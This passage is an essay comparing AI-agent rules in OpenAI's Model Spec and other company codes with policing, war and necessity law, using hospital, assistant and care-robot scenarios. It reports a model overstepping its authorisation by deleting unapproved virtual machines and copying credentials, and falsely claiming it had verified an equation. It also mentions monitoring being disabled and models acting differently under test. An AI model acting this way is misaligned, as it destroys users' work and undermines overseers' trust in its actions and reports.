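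The rules for agents are root rules. OpenAI added them in September 2025, as its models moved beyond chat, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It updated the Spec again on 18 August 2026. The notes on that update list no change to the rules for agents, but they mention a few small changes without describing them.

The table matches the main rules with the legal duties they most resemble.

| Rule in the Model Spec | Closest legal counterpart |
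|---|---|
| Pursue only goals that follow from instructions | None; police have a standing duty to keep order |
| Tailor actions narrowly and prefer reversible steps | Least harmful means, in policing |
| Keep side effects proportionate to the objective | Wartime proportionality, in its structure |
| Back up data and do a trial run before irreversible steps | Precautions, in both standards |
| Ask before a costly action if the instructions are unclear | The duty to verify targets, in war, and step-by-step escalation, in policing |
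| Do nothing if two root rules conflict | None |

### Staying within an agreed scope

Under OpenAI's rules, an agent may act only within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether this is right. If the only suitable hotel then brought the total to $4,200, the agent would have to ask the user again.

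Every scope must include a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the agent delegates work to other agents, those agents must keep to the same scope. The agent may not hack, deceive or acquire resources unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. OpenAI also warns against scopes that are too narrow, because users who have to approve every trivial step may start to approve everything automatically.

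The rule has no exception for emergencies, or even for actions that seem to be in the user's interest. If the water company's agent discovered intruders altering the chemical dosing, a constraint modelled on the policing standard could let it cut the network connection at once. Under the Model Spec, it would have to raise the alarm and get approval before disconnecting, unless the company had already included disconnection in the scope. This is stricter than policing, since an officer who sees an attack can stop it without asking permission.

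The strict rule could have a terrible result if nobody answered the alarm, but it also makes the agent harder to manipulate with an invented emergency. OpenAI tells its models not to reinterpret the Spec because a message claims, for instance, that thousands of people will otherwise die. A company can reduce the rule's danger by deciding in advance what its agent may do in foreseeable emergencies. A person then decides what counts as an emergency, although the agent still has to recognise one.

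### Minimising side effects

Even within its scope, an agent must "minimize side effects", especially irreversible ones, and keep each action "proportionate to the established objectives". It should prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users and are easy to undo, ideally by the agent itself.

OpenAI illustrates its rule on side effects with a user who asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. A compliant agent offers to show the user the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. An agent that immediately starts deleting emails violates the rule, even though the user asked for the deletion. An agent must also treat side effects as real when it suspects it is being tested. Otherwise, it could behave recklessly in tests, or carefully only in tests, and developers would learn little from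 the results.

The rules described so far are close to the policing standard, but the Model Spec's rule for weighing harm has the structure of the wartime one, with the user's objective in place of military advantage. Under it, an agent weighs side effects against that objective, whatever it is, and not only against the harm that the action prevents.

An agent might book five clinic appointments and plan to cancel four so that its user has a choice of times. The policing formula forbids this because it gives no weight to the user's convenience. Under the Model Spec, the agent should consider the other patients, but the text does not specify how much disruption to them a choice of times would justify. Narrow tailoring rules out the bookings if the agent can get the same choice by phoning the clinics. If it cannot, the only remaining limit is the vague requirement of proportionality.

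Bystanders also get less protection than users from the rule against "bad surprises". OpenAI defines these as unexpected, lasting harms from actions that the user might not have intended to allow. If a user knows that other patients will lose appointments and does not mind, the harm to those patients does not surprise the user.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) allows the duty to limit side effects to be weighed against other goals. A model should balance minimising irreversible actions and keeping them proportionate against considerations such as finishing the task quickly and effectively. Under the absolute necessity test, by contrast, an officer may not shoot a suspect just because an arrest would take longer. A more flexible rule is reasonable for agents, because many side effects are trivial and a user's time has value, but it leaves the agent to decide when speed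 justifies harm to someone else.

### Inaction and the ban on enforcing the law

When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This usually makes sense for software, because most tasks can wait until a person has looked at the problem. Police cannot default to inaction in the same way, because a state must protect life as well as refrain from taking it. In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights faulted the authorities partly for not stopping the suspects at the border.

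Stopping partway through a task can also do harm. If an agent shuts down a clinic's old booking system and stops before starting the new one, patients cannot make appointments. OpenAI partly anticipates this by telling agents to prepare for a sudden shutdown before they take irreversible steps.

The Model Spec also prohibits the model from having goals of its own, including self-preservation, evading shutdown and "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples of the last. An agent that finds signs of fraud in its user's accounts can therefore refuse to help conceal the fraud, but it is not allowed to report the user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI leaves that decision to people. It uses automated monitoring to find violations of its usage policies, and may refer a case to law enforcement after human review if there is an imminent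 threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

The ban protects innocent people from false alarms like those in the pension company example. But it also means that a serious crime may go unreported if an agent is the only witness. Human employees in that position can go to the authorities, and many countries protect them if they do.

However, OpenAI bans only enforcement that an agent starts on its own initiative. A bank can instruct its agent to freeze suspicious accounts, and a shop can have its agent refuse refunds to customers suspected of fraud. The agent then has power over people who never agreed to its scope. Under the Model Spec's proportionality rule, the agent weighs the harm to a customer against its objective of stopping fraud. Unlike the policing standard, the rule does not specify how strong the evidence against the customer must be.

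### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page document as meant to keep people in control of very capable AI. The code covers only the models that Microsoft develops itself, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026).

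Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training because it wanted public comments first. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of Microsoft's intentions, and nobody can yet test whether its models comply.

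Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct bars models from helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyber operations and trying to evade human oversight. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must let a task fail if they can complete it only by working around the rules.

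That last requirement resembles the judgment in *Nachova*, which held that the police should have let two harmless fugitives go. In both cases, a legitimate aim does not justify every means of achieving it. The duty to accept shutdown fits the idea that an agent has no right of self-defence. But human control does not by itself protect bystanders, because an agent that obeys every instruction and accepts every shutdown can still harm a stranger if its user tells it to.

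### Anthropic's constitution and human rights

Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants its Claude models to act and why. Yuval Shany, who co-wrote *Programmed to Obey*, has criticised it for not naming human rights. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, has made the same criticism.

The omission matters here because the policing standard comes mainly from human rights law. A reference to human rights would connect a company's rules to decades of judgments on necessity, proportionality and the duty to investigate. It would also give people harmed by an agent a standard that the company did not write and cannot change.

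One possible reply is that a document can protect life, privacy and fair treatment without calling them human rights. Another is that the treaties bind states and offer little guidance on when software may cancel a booking. The Model Spec gives this second reply some support. OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" to its mission in an overview written mainly for human readers, but its rules on scope and side effects do not mention them, so naming them gives the clinic's other patients no extra protection. Naming human rights would probably make a practical difference only if the developer also worked out what they require of an agent in particular situations.

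### A resemblance without a source in police law

None of these companies says that it took its rules from police law. OpenAI compares the scope of autonomy to the scope of work a consulting firm and its client agree on. It also cites the principle of least privilege from software security, under which a program gets only the access it needs. OpenAI compares the Model Spec as a whole to a written constitution and the case law that interprets it.

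Some of the shared vocabulary also has a broader origin. American courts ask whether many kinds of laws are "narrowly tailored", and European courts apply proportionality to matters as different as surveillance and planning permission. Anyone who wants to limit a powerful subordinate may arrive at similar rules, so the resemblance is weak evidence that developers regard policing as the right model.

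Developers have adopted terms such as "proportionate" without the court judgments that give them content. Police can read *McCann* and *Nachova* to learn what "absolutely necessary" means, but anyone who wants to know what "proportionate" means for an agent has only a few short examples, such as the one about promotional emails.

### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI does not claim that its models fully comply with the Model Spec. It explains that training may lag behind changes to the Spec, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation.

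In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well its models comply with its Model Spec, using 596 short prompts. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, and the test did not yet cover agents, so it does not show whether models keep to an agreed scope or limit their side effects.

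OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models it released in July, provides better evidence on agents. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI took the beginnings of its staff's real coding sessions and had both Sol and the previous model, GPT-5.5, continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems.

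Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model for real work. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and had not seen Sol reach level 4, which covers acts that are part of a broader harmful plan. It attributed most of the misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions. Sol tended to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it, which is the opposite of what the scope rule requires.

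In one incident, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist only as software), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the report. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It killed running processes there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

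This incident violated nearly every rule for agents in the Model Spec. Sol acted on machines outside the scope, took irreversible steps, and did not ask first, though a single question would have prevented the damage. The mistake at Stockwell was different because officers there believed they had found the right man. Sol had the correct names and replaced them, so even a lenient honest-belief test would not excuse its actions.

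In another incident, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials on one machine, copied credentials to another and restarted the job. The aim was legitimate, but nobody had authorised Sol to search for or copy the credentials. Sol also updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although the script had simply been given the expected answer. False reports like this one are another reason to keep independent logs.

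The system card also contains tests of specific behaviour. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids overwriting the user's changes | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Avoids overwriting them and completes the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| User confirmation for financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| User confirmation for high-stakes communication | 0.98 | 0.99 |
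| Other user confirmations | 0.94 | 0.93 |

If the first score is the share of tasks in which a model left the user's changes intact, failures rose from 12% to 17%. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke such mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. OpenAI also notes that earlier models had extra instructions to be cautious, whereas it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data even without those instructions.

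Scores for confirming payments and important messages are close to perfect. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is plausible. An agent can easily tell when a rule to ask before every payment applies, but to limit side effects it must first notice that there may be a problem. Developers also have reasons not to make agents ask too often. In the same system card, OpenAI tests for needless requests for permission and treats them as a way of avoiding work.

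More encouragingly, planned deletions were more explicit in Sol's written reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, so a monitor that read the reasoning could catch them more easily. OpenAI also advised users to supervise the agent's work, particularly on long tasks. This is sensible, but it shifts some of the responsibility for preventing harm to users, who may approve things without reading them.

Soon after the release, several developers said that the model had deleted files or entire databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a summary that an AI system wrote from news coverage. One user, Matt Shumer, acknowledged that he had given the model full access to his computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. These reports do not establish how common such losses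 are, but they resemble the incidents OpenAI had seen internally. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which may behave differently.

*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If agents carried out unauthorised attacks, they broke one of the clearest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which prohibits hacking unless the instructions explicitly authorise it.

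### One model for civilian and military users

The same general model can book a restaurant table for one customer and analyse intelligence for another. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how hard it can be to agree on limits for both uses. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

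Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

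The government's concern is understandable, because an army needs to know that a supplier will not change how its systems behave during an operation. But developers can impose a harm constraint only because they can influence how a model behaves. If a military customer insists on being free to use a model in any way the law permits, the developer can refuse the contract or supply a version with different limits.

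A separate version of the model would let the military apply the wartime standard where it is legally relevant, without giving the same permissions to an agent that books restaurants. The model would also not have to infer from a conversation whether it is being used in a war. The developer would still have to decide whether to supply it for uses the developer considers wrong, such as autonomous weapons, even if the law of war does not prohibit them.

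## Which standard suits AI agents in civilian settings

A developer can model a harm constraint on the policing standard, on wartime proportionality, or on at least two other standards. One is the law for private persons, who may defend themselves and others and may sometimes break a law in an emergency. Another is a mixed rule that holds an agent to the policing limits on harm but gives it no power to use force. For software, "force" has to include any step that deliberately harms or constrains a person to stop a threat, such as locking an account.

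The first three candidates are existing law. Courts and legislatures made these standards for people, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. The mixed rule is only a proposal that combines parts of the others.

### The best case for the wartime model

The policing formula counts only the harm that an action prevents, but agents do much of their good in other ways. For example, an agent copying a million old books from a university for a free public library might slow the university's website for an hour one night, making a few dozen students wait. The policing formula would give no weight to the many thousands of readers who may benefit. The wartime formula would let the agent continue, because the delay is not excessive compared with that benefit.

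A strict limit can also make an agent fail to act. If every option hurts somebody a little, an agent that must show each harm to be absolutely necessary may keep looking for a harmless option until it is too late. Some attacks leave almost no time to respond. In 2017, the NotPetya malware reportedly brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, less time than most people would need to answer a phone call and understand the problem.

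Fast attacks are a reason to let AI agents act without asking, but not to let them do more harm. The argument from speed conflates these two permissions. Police officers also have to decide in seconds, and the absolute necessity test still applies to them.

The law of war also tolerates incidental harm only in attacks on lawful targets. Without that condition, an agent could harm strangers whenever its project was valuable enough, which is more than the law allows an army. But this argument does not rule out attacks on malware or the servers that control it, which resemble military objectives because they do damage and destroying them brings a definite advantage. A developer could allow attacks only on such targets and accept some incidental harm. The main difficulty would then be practical, because the servers often belong to someone uninvolved.

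The vagueness of "advantage" is another weakness of the wartime model, but the policing formula is somewhat vague too. If a user misses a cheap flight and loses $200, that could be described as either a harm or a missed benefit. A developer would have to decide which disappointments count as harms.

The students still have a bystander's claim, since they did nothing to cause the delay and may never read the books. That claim is strong because one group bears the harm and another gets the benefit. It is much weaker when the same people share both. If each patient in a hospital has a 1 in 100 chance of harm from a cyberattack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm from the shutdown that would stop it, every patient has reason to want the shutdown, even though it may harm one of them. An agent that regularly takes from strangers to benefit its user can't defend the harm this way, because the strangers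 don't share the benefit.

For harms as trivial as a slow website, a developer can let ordinary benefits count, without letting them outweigh a stranger's savings.

### What police have and an agent lacks

Police may use force because the state has given them a job that no AI agent has. The European Court of Human Rights described part of that job in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Paul Paget-Lewis, a London teacher, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school met the police five times in spring 1987. Over the following months, someone repeatedly attacked the family's home and property. In December, police decided to arrest Paget-Lewis, but he disappeared. On 7 March 1988, he killed Ahmet's father, Ali, and wounded Ahmet.

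The court held that a state violates the right to life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. It rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach this duty. But it also held that the duty must not put an impossible burden on the police, who must also respect the suspect's rights.

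On the facts, the court found no violation of the right to life, though the warning signs look much clearer in hindsight. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and judged that he was not mentally ill. Nothing linked him to the attacks on the house. The family said he had announced three times that he would commit a murder, but the court thought these statements did not identify the Osmans as his targets.

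British police now issue "Osman warnings" to people whose lives are under threat. A warning is often the mildest useful step, and it requires no force against the suspect.

By analogy, the judgment weakens the case for giving agents police powers. Police officers need some means of intervening because they are not allowed to stand by, whereas an agent without a duty to protect can usually stop. Even a duty to protect would not by itself justify giving an agent police powers, since the court expected only measures "within the scope of their powers". An agent working for a hospital may help carry out the hospital's duty to its patients, but only with powers that the hospital itself has.

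Police and AI agents also differ in training and authority. An AI model may have been trained on more police manuals than any officer has read, but officers also practise under supervision, and a department can decide which of them to arm. People who object to how police use force can complain to a public body or vote for someone who promises to change the rules, but they have no similar say over a company's agent.

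One can object that it makes no difference to a person in danger whether the rescuer is a police officer. The law partly supports this objection, because it lets private people intervene too.

### What private people may do in an emergency

In English law, anyone may use reasonable force to defend another person or prevent a crime. New York law lets people use force if they reasonably believe it necessary to protect themselves or someone else from imminent unlawful force. Outside the home, private people in New York must retreat instead of using deadly force if they can do so in complete safety, but police officers have no such duty. An AI agent can usually retreat by stopping its task.

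The necessity defence can apply in an emergency even when there is no attacker. New York's rule, set out in the State Senate's *Justification; generally* (2014), requires that the injury be imminent, that the situation arose through no fault of the person who acts, and that the act be necessary as an emergency measure. By ordinary standards, avoiding the injury must also "clearly outweigh" avoiding the harm that the broken law exists to prevent. A defendant may not rely only on the view that the law is bad.

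The standard examples of the necessity defence are modest. *People v. Craig*, a judgment of New York's highest court, mentions destroying property to stop a fire from spreading, sheltering in an empty cabin during a blizzard and throwing cargo overboard to save a ship. Courts have resisted wider uses. New York Appellate Digest (2022) reports that a man hit a small dog with a broom handle as it bit at his trouser leg, and said he wanted to avoid an infection. The court held that the grand jury did not need an instruction on the defence. In a judgment on FindLaw, a court refused the defence to people who said they had acted to prevent an imminent public harm to a community garden.

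English judges are just as cautious about accepting necessity as a defence. In 1884, they convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a 17-year-old cabin boy, although the sailors were starving and the boy would probably have died anyway. In 1971, Lord Denning refused the defence to homeless people who had occupied empty council houses, because he feared allowing it would lead to disorder.

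The main exception came in 2000, when the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins. The operation would kill one twin, but without it both would probably die within six months. Lord Justice Brooke, one of the three judges, required that the act avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than reasonably necessary, and cause no harm disproportionate to the evil avoided.

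These conditions are close to the policing standard, and in some respects private people get less leeway than police. In New York, a private person who uses force to make an arrest must be right that the suspect committed the offence, while an officer needs only a reasonable belief. By analogy, an agent without public authority should bear more of the risk of its own mistakes. A developer could also adopt the word "clearly", so that a small estimated advantage would never justify harming someone.

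Private law, however, has a serious flaw as a complete model for agents. A person raises the defence of necessity before a judge after acting, and few people rely on it lightly because they may go to prison if it fails. The law can leave the defence vague because it is rarely used. If a developer turned it into a permission, an agent could use it many times a day without that deterrent.

Private law in England and New York also imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, though parents, carers and hospitals have duties to the people in their charge. It does offer a useful rule, which is that people may have to pay for damage they were justified in causing. In 1910, Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a shipowner had to pay a dock's owner $500 because the ship had damaged the dock while tied to it during a violent storm, even though the crew had acted sensibly in keeping it there. A company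 whose agent justifiably damages a bystander's property could have to pay in the same way.

### Policing limits without police powers

Under the mixed rule, an agent that notices a threat may refuse to help, warn people and call a human. It may not decide on its own to harm one person to protect another. It may carry out a protective measure only if someone with authority over the matter has approved it, either at the time or beforehand for a described emergency.

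The policing limits still apply when an action has been approved, and the approval has to be specific. "Disconnect a ward if files on it are being encrypted and nobody answers within a minute" is specific enough, but "do whatever is necessary to protect the hospital" would give the agent back the power that the rule withholds. Nobody should be able to approve force that is likely to kill.

The mixed rule will sometimes have terrible results. An agent may see a danger that nobody foresaw, fail to reach anyone, and let someone die whom it could have saved by doing much less harm to somebody else. It makes no difference to the victim whether the agent caused the death or only allowed it. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will therefore want the agent to intervene whenever the expected benefit is large enough.

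The reply depends on how often agents would be wrong. When real emergencies are rare, most alarms are false, and some will be tricks. This argument is about present-day reliability and would be much weaker if agents became far better than people at recognising real emergencies, though someone would still have to give them the authority to act.

How hard it is to reach a human also matters. If a company sells a monitoring agent but leaves its emergency line unstaffed at night, the agent's inaction can be much more harmful than it needs to be. The company's decision not to staff the line deserves the same scrutiny as the planning in *McCann*.

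### Loosening a test made for lethal force

The absolute necessity test would be far too strict for a harm as small as a delayed email, and human rights law already applies a looser test to interference with privacy. The question is which parts of the test can change as the harm gets smaller.

When the harm is less serious, more aims can justify it. Police may not kill to protect property, but an agent may reasonably delay one customer's payment to protect another's savings. The danger being prevented can also be less certain and less immediate, because a mistake will do less damage. At every level, an agent should still not do harm that it could easily avoid, and it should count the harm to people other than its user. The table gives one possible scale.

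| Likely harm to someone else | What can justify it | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| A brief inconvenience, such as a slow website | Any lawful task, if there is no easy way to avoid the harm | Nobody |
| A loss that can be put right, such as a delayed payment | Preventing a clearly greater harm, including a financial one | Someone with authority, in advance |
| A lasting loss of money, data or access | Preventing a much greater harm that will happen soon | Someone with authority, at the time if possible |
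| Physical restraint | Preventing an imminent serious injury | A qualified professional, for a particular person and danger |

For the second and third rows, a developer could express New York's "clearly outweigh" as a number. The agent may act only if

*p* × *e* × *L* ≥ *k* × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *e* is the chance that the measure stops it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, *C* is the expected harm from the measure, and *k* is a safety margin. With *k* = 1, the agent acts whenever it expects to do more good than harm. With *k* = 3, it will still do no net harm on average if it has overestimated the threat by a factor of up to three.

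An agent that looks after an accounting firm's servers sees that a disk is filling up. It estimates a 15% chance that this will crash the payroll system, which would cost $20,000. It could certainly prevent the crash by deleting another team's temporary files, at an expected cost to that team of $1,500. The expected loss from a crash is $3,000, so the agent would delete the files if *k* = 1. If *k* = 3, the threshold is $4,500 and the agent must ask first. If the true chance of a crash is only 5%, the expected loss is $1,000, and deleting the files would do more harm than good.

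A larger margin also makes the agent pass up some worthwhile actions, so *k* should be low for steps that are easy to undo and high for those that are not. No legal source supplies the right value of *k*. The developer also has to monitor total harm across actions, since the scale covers only single actions.

### A hospital under attack

At 3 am, an AI agent that monitors a hospital's network detects a computer on one ward rapidly encrypting files. It estimates an 80% chance that the cause is ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. The only other possible cause is a badly timed software update. Ransomware would spread through the whole hospital in about five minutes and seriously harm two patients on average, through missed or delayed treatment. The on-call engineer usually takes 15 minutes to respond.

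The agent can call the engineer and wait, call the engineer and disconnect the one computer, or cut off the whole ward, which would leave the nurses without electronic medication records. The figures are invented, and "harm" means the expected number of patients seriously harmed.

| Option | Chance of stopping a real attack | Harm from the measure itself | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and wait | 10% | 0 | 1.44 |
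| Disconnect one computer | 60% | 0.001 | 0.64 |
| Cut off the ward | 95% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

A constraint modelled on the policing standard would let the agent cut off the ward because people are in physical danger, time is short, and the milder option would fail in 40% of real attacks. The agent would have to warn the nurses as it acted and reconnect the ward as soon as it was safe to do so. The hospital should already have prepared paper records.

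Wartime proportionality gives the same answer, but its reasoning would permit risking harm in more cases. If the attack threatened only the hospital's billing records, a policing standard would not let the agent endanger patients to save the records. Under a wartime standard, the agent could argue that a 5% chance of seriously harming one patient was not excessive compared with the loss of millions of dollars.

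The necessity defence also fits well, because cutting off a ward to save a hospital is like destroying property to stop a fire. In New York, however, the defence would fail if the actor had caused the emergency, for instance by opening the infected attachment.

Under the mixed rule, the agent may cut off the ward only if the hospital approved this in advance. Without approval, it has to call and wait, which raises the expected harm from 0.13 patients to 1.44. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to decide on such approvals before they switch an agent on.

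The chance of an attack has little effect on the decision, because cutting off the ward remains the best option until that chance drops to about 7%. A patient on the ward who depends on a networked device would change the decision. If the shutdown itself would seriously harm more than about 0.56 patients on average, the agent should disconnect only the one computer.

### An assistant that suspects its user

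AI companies already have to decide whether to tell the police about a user. OpenAI makes that decision after human review, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Both choices can have grave consequences. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026, before killing herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI would report the account under its newer criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. A report might not have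 prevented a shooting eight months later, but it would have given the police a chance to intervene.

The new criteria are looser than the *Osman* test, which requires an identified person at risk. That is not necessarily a mistake, since *Osman* sets out when police must act, and they may investigate on weaker grounds. But looser criteria will also lead companies to refer more innocent people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many of these referrals led to arrests or charges. One case OpenAI cited as a success involved a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

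Other cases support reporting more strongly. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she visited and planned to wait for her in a car park. OpenAI reported him, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he owned no guns, so it is uncertain whether he would have attacked her. Anthropic has also made such reports. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman who had allegedly threatened in a Claude chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

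Now suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant with access to its user's email and calendar sees 1,000 conversations in which a user talks about killing someone. Twenty of the users really plan to do it, and the other 980 are angry, joking or writing fiction. If the assistant refuses to help and tries to calm the user, it prevents 20% of the attacks. If it also alerts human reviewers, they raise the share prevented to 60% but wrongly report 5% of the innocent users. If it instead reports every user directly to the police, it prevents 70%.

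| Response | Attacks prevented | Attacks not prevented | Innocent users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and talk | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Also alert reviewers | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Report everyone directly | 14 | 6 | 980 |

Using the reviewers prevents eight more attacks but leads to 49 false reports, or about six for each attack prevented. Direct reporting prevents two more but adds 931 false reports, or about 466 for each. A false report can lead to weeks in jail, though some people would accept even 466 of them to save a life. Police who received nearly a thousand false reports would also probably start to take such reports less seriously.

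Under the policing model, the assistant should go to the reviewers first, because that is a milder option that works almost as well. It could contact the police directly if an attack was imminent and no reviewer answered. It could lock the user's devices only if that would stop the attack.

Read strictly, the wartime standard protects the user, because talking about violence does not make a civilian a lawful target, and an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. But if a developer drops the requirement of a lawful target and only weighs harm against benefit, 980 false reports might not seem excessive next to 14 prevented attacks.

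Private law lets anyone call the police in good faith but usually doesn't require it. Therapists are an exception in some places. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that they must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a similar duty for online providers. They would have to report clear threats, and an independent body of experts would judge difficult cases. The paper concedes that the duty might not have covered Tumbler Ridge.

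The mixed rule tells the assistant to refuse, try to calm the user and alert the reviewers. An independent body would be well suited to reviewing these alerts, because a company may underreport to keep its users' trust or overreport to avoid blame. If the user named a victim and said that he was outside her house with a gun, the assistant should call the emergency services directly, and the company should have approved such calls in advance.

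### A care robot and a confused patient

An 84-year-old man recovering from a hip operation wakes at night, confused, and tries to get out of bed. A care robot is beside him, and a nurse can be there in two minutes. The robot can call her and do nothing else, call her while it talks to him and offers an arm to lean on, or call her and hold him down. Holding him down is likely to frighten him and carries its own 5% risk of serious injury if he struggles. The table uses invented figures to show the total chance of serious injury, both at the bedside and if he has reached the top of a staircase.

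| Option | At the bedside | At the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Call the nurse | 10% | 40% |
| Call, talk and offer an arm | 4% | 25% |
| Call and hold him | 6% | 8% |

Under the policing model, the robot may not hold the patient at the bedside, because offering an arm is milder and safer. At the stairs, it could hold him briefly, using no more strength than needed, until the nurse arrived.

Wartime proportionality hardly makes sense for this case, because there is no enemy and the only person who might be harmed is the patient the robot is trying to protect. The standard would also be dangerous if a care home could count running a night shift with fewer nurses as an advantage, since the robot could then hold patients down to save on wages.

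English law has a rule for human carers that fits much better. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a carer may restrain a person who lacks the capacity to decide if the carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Parliament wrote this rule for people, so it doesn't settle whether a care home may use a robot to restrain a patient. The rule also applies here only because the patient is confused. If he understood the risk and wanted to walk anyway, neither a nurse nor a robot could hold him for his own good.

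The mixed rule forbids the robot to hold the man on its own initiative, whether at the bedside or at the stairs. This has no downside at the bedside, but at the stairs it raises his chance of serious injury from 8% to 25%, which makes the stairs the hardest of the three cases for the rule. The usual objection to harming one person for the sake of another does not apply, since the harm and the benefit fall on the same man. Heyns's dignity argument was about weapons, and a bad fall would also harm the man's dignity.

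A doctor could reduce the problem by approving, in this patient's care plan, a brief hold at the stairs, after tests had shown that the robot could do it safely. A gate at the top of the stairs might work better, because it could not grip a frightened man too hard. It would also restrict his freedom, so it would need the same justification.
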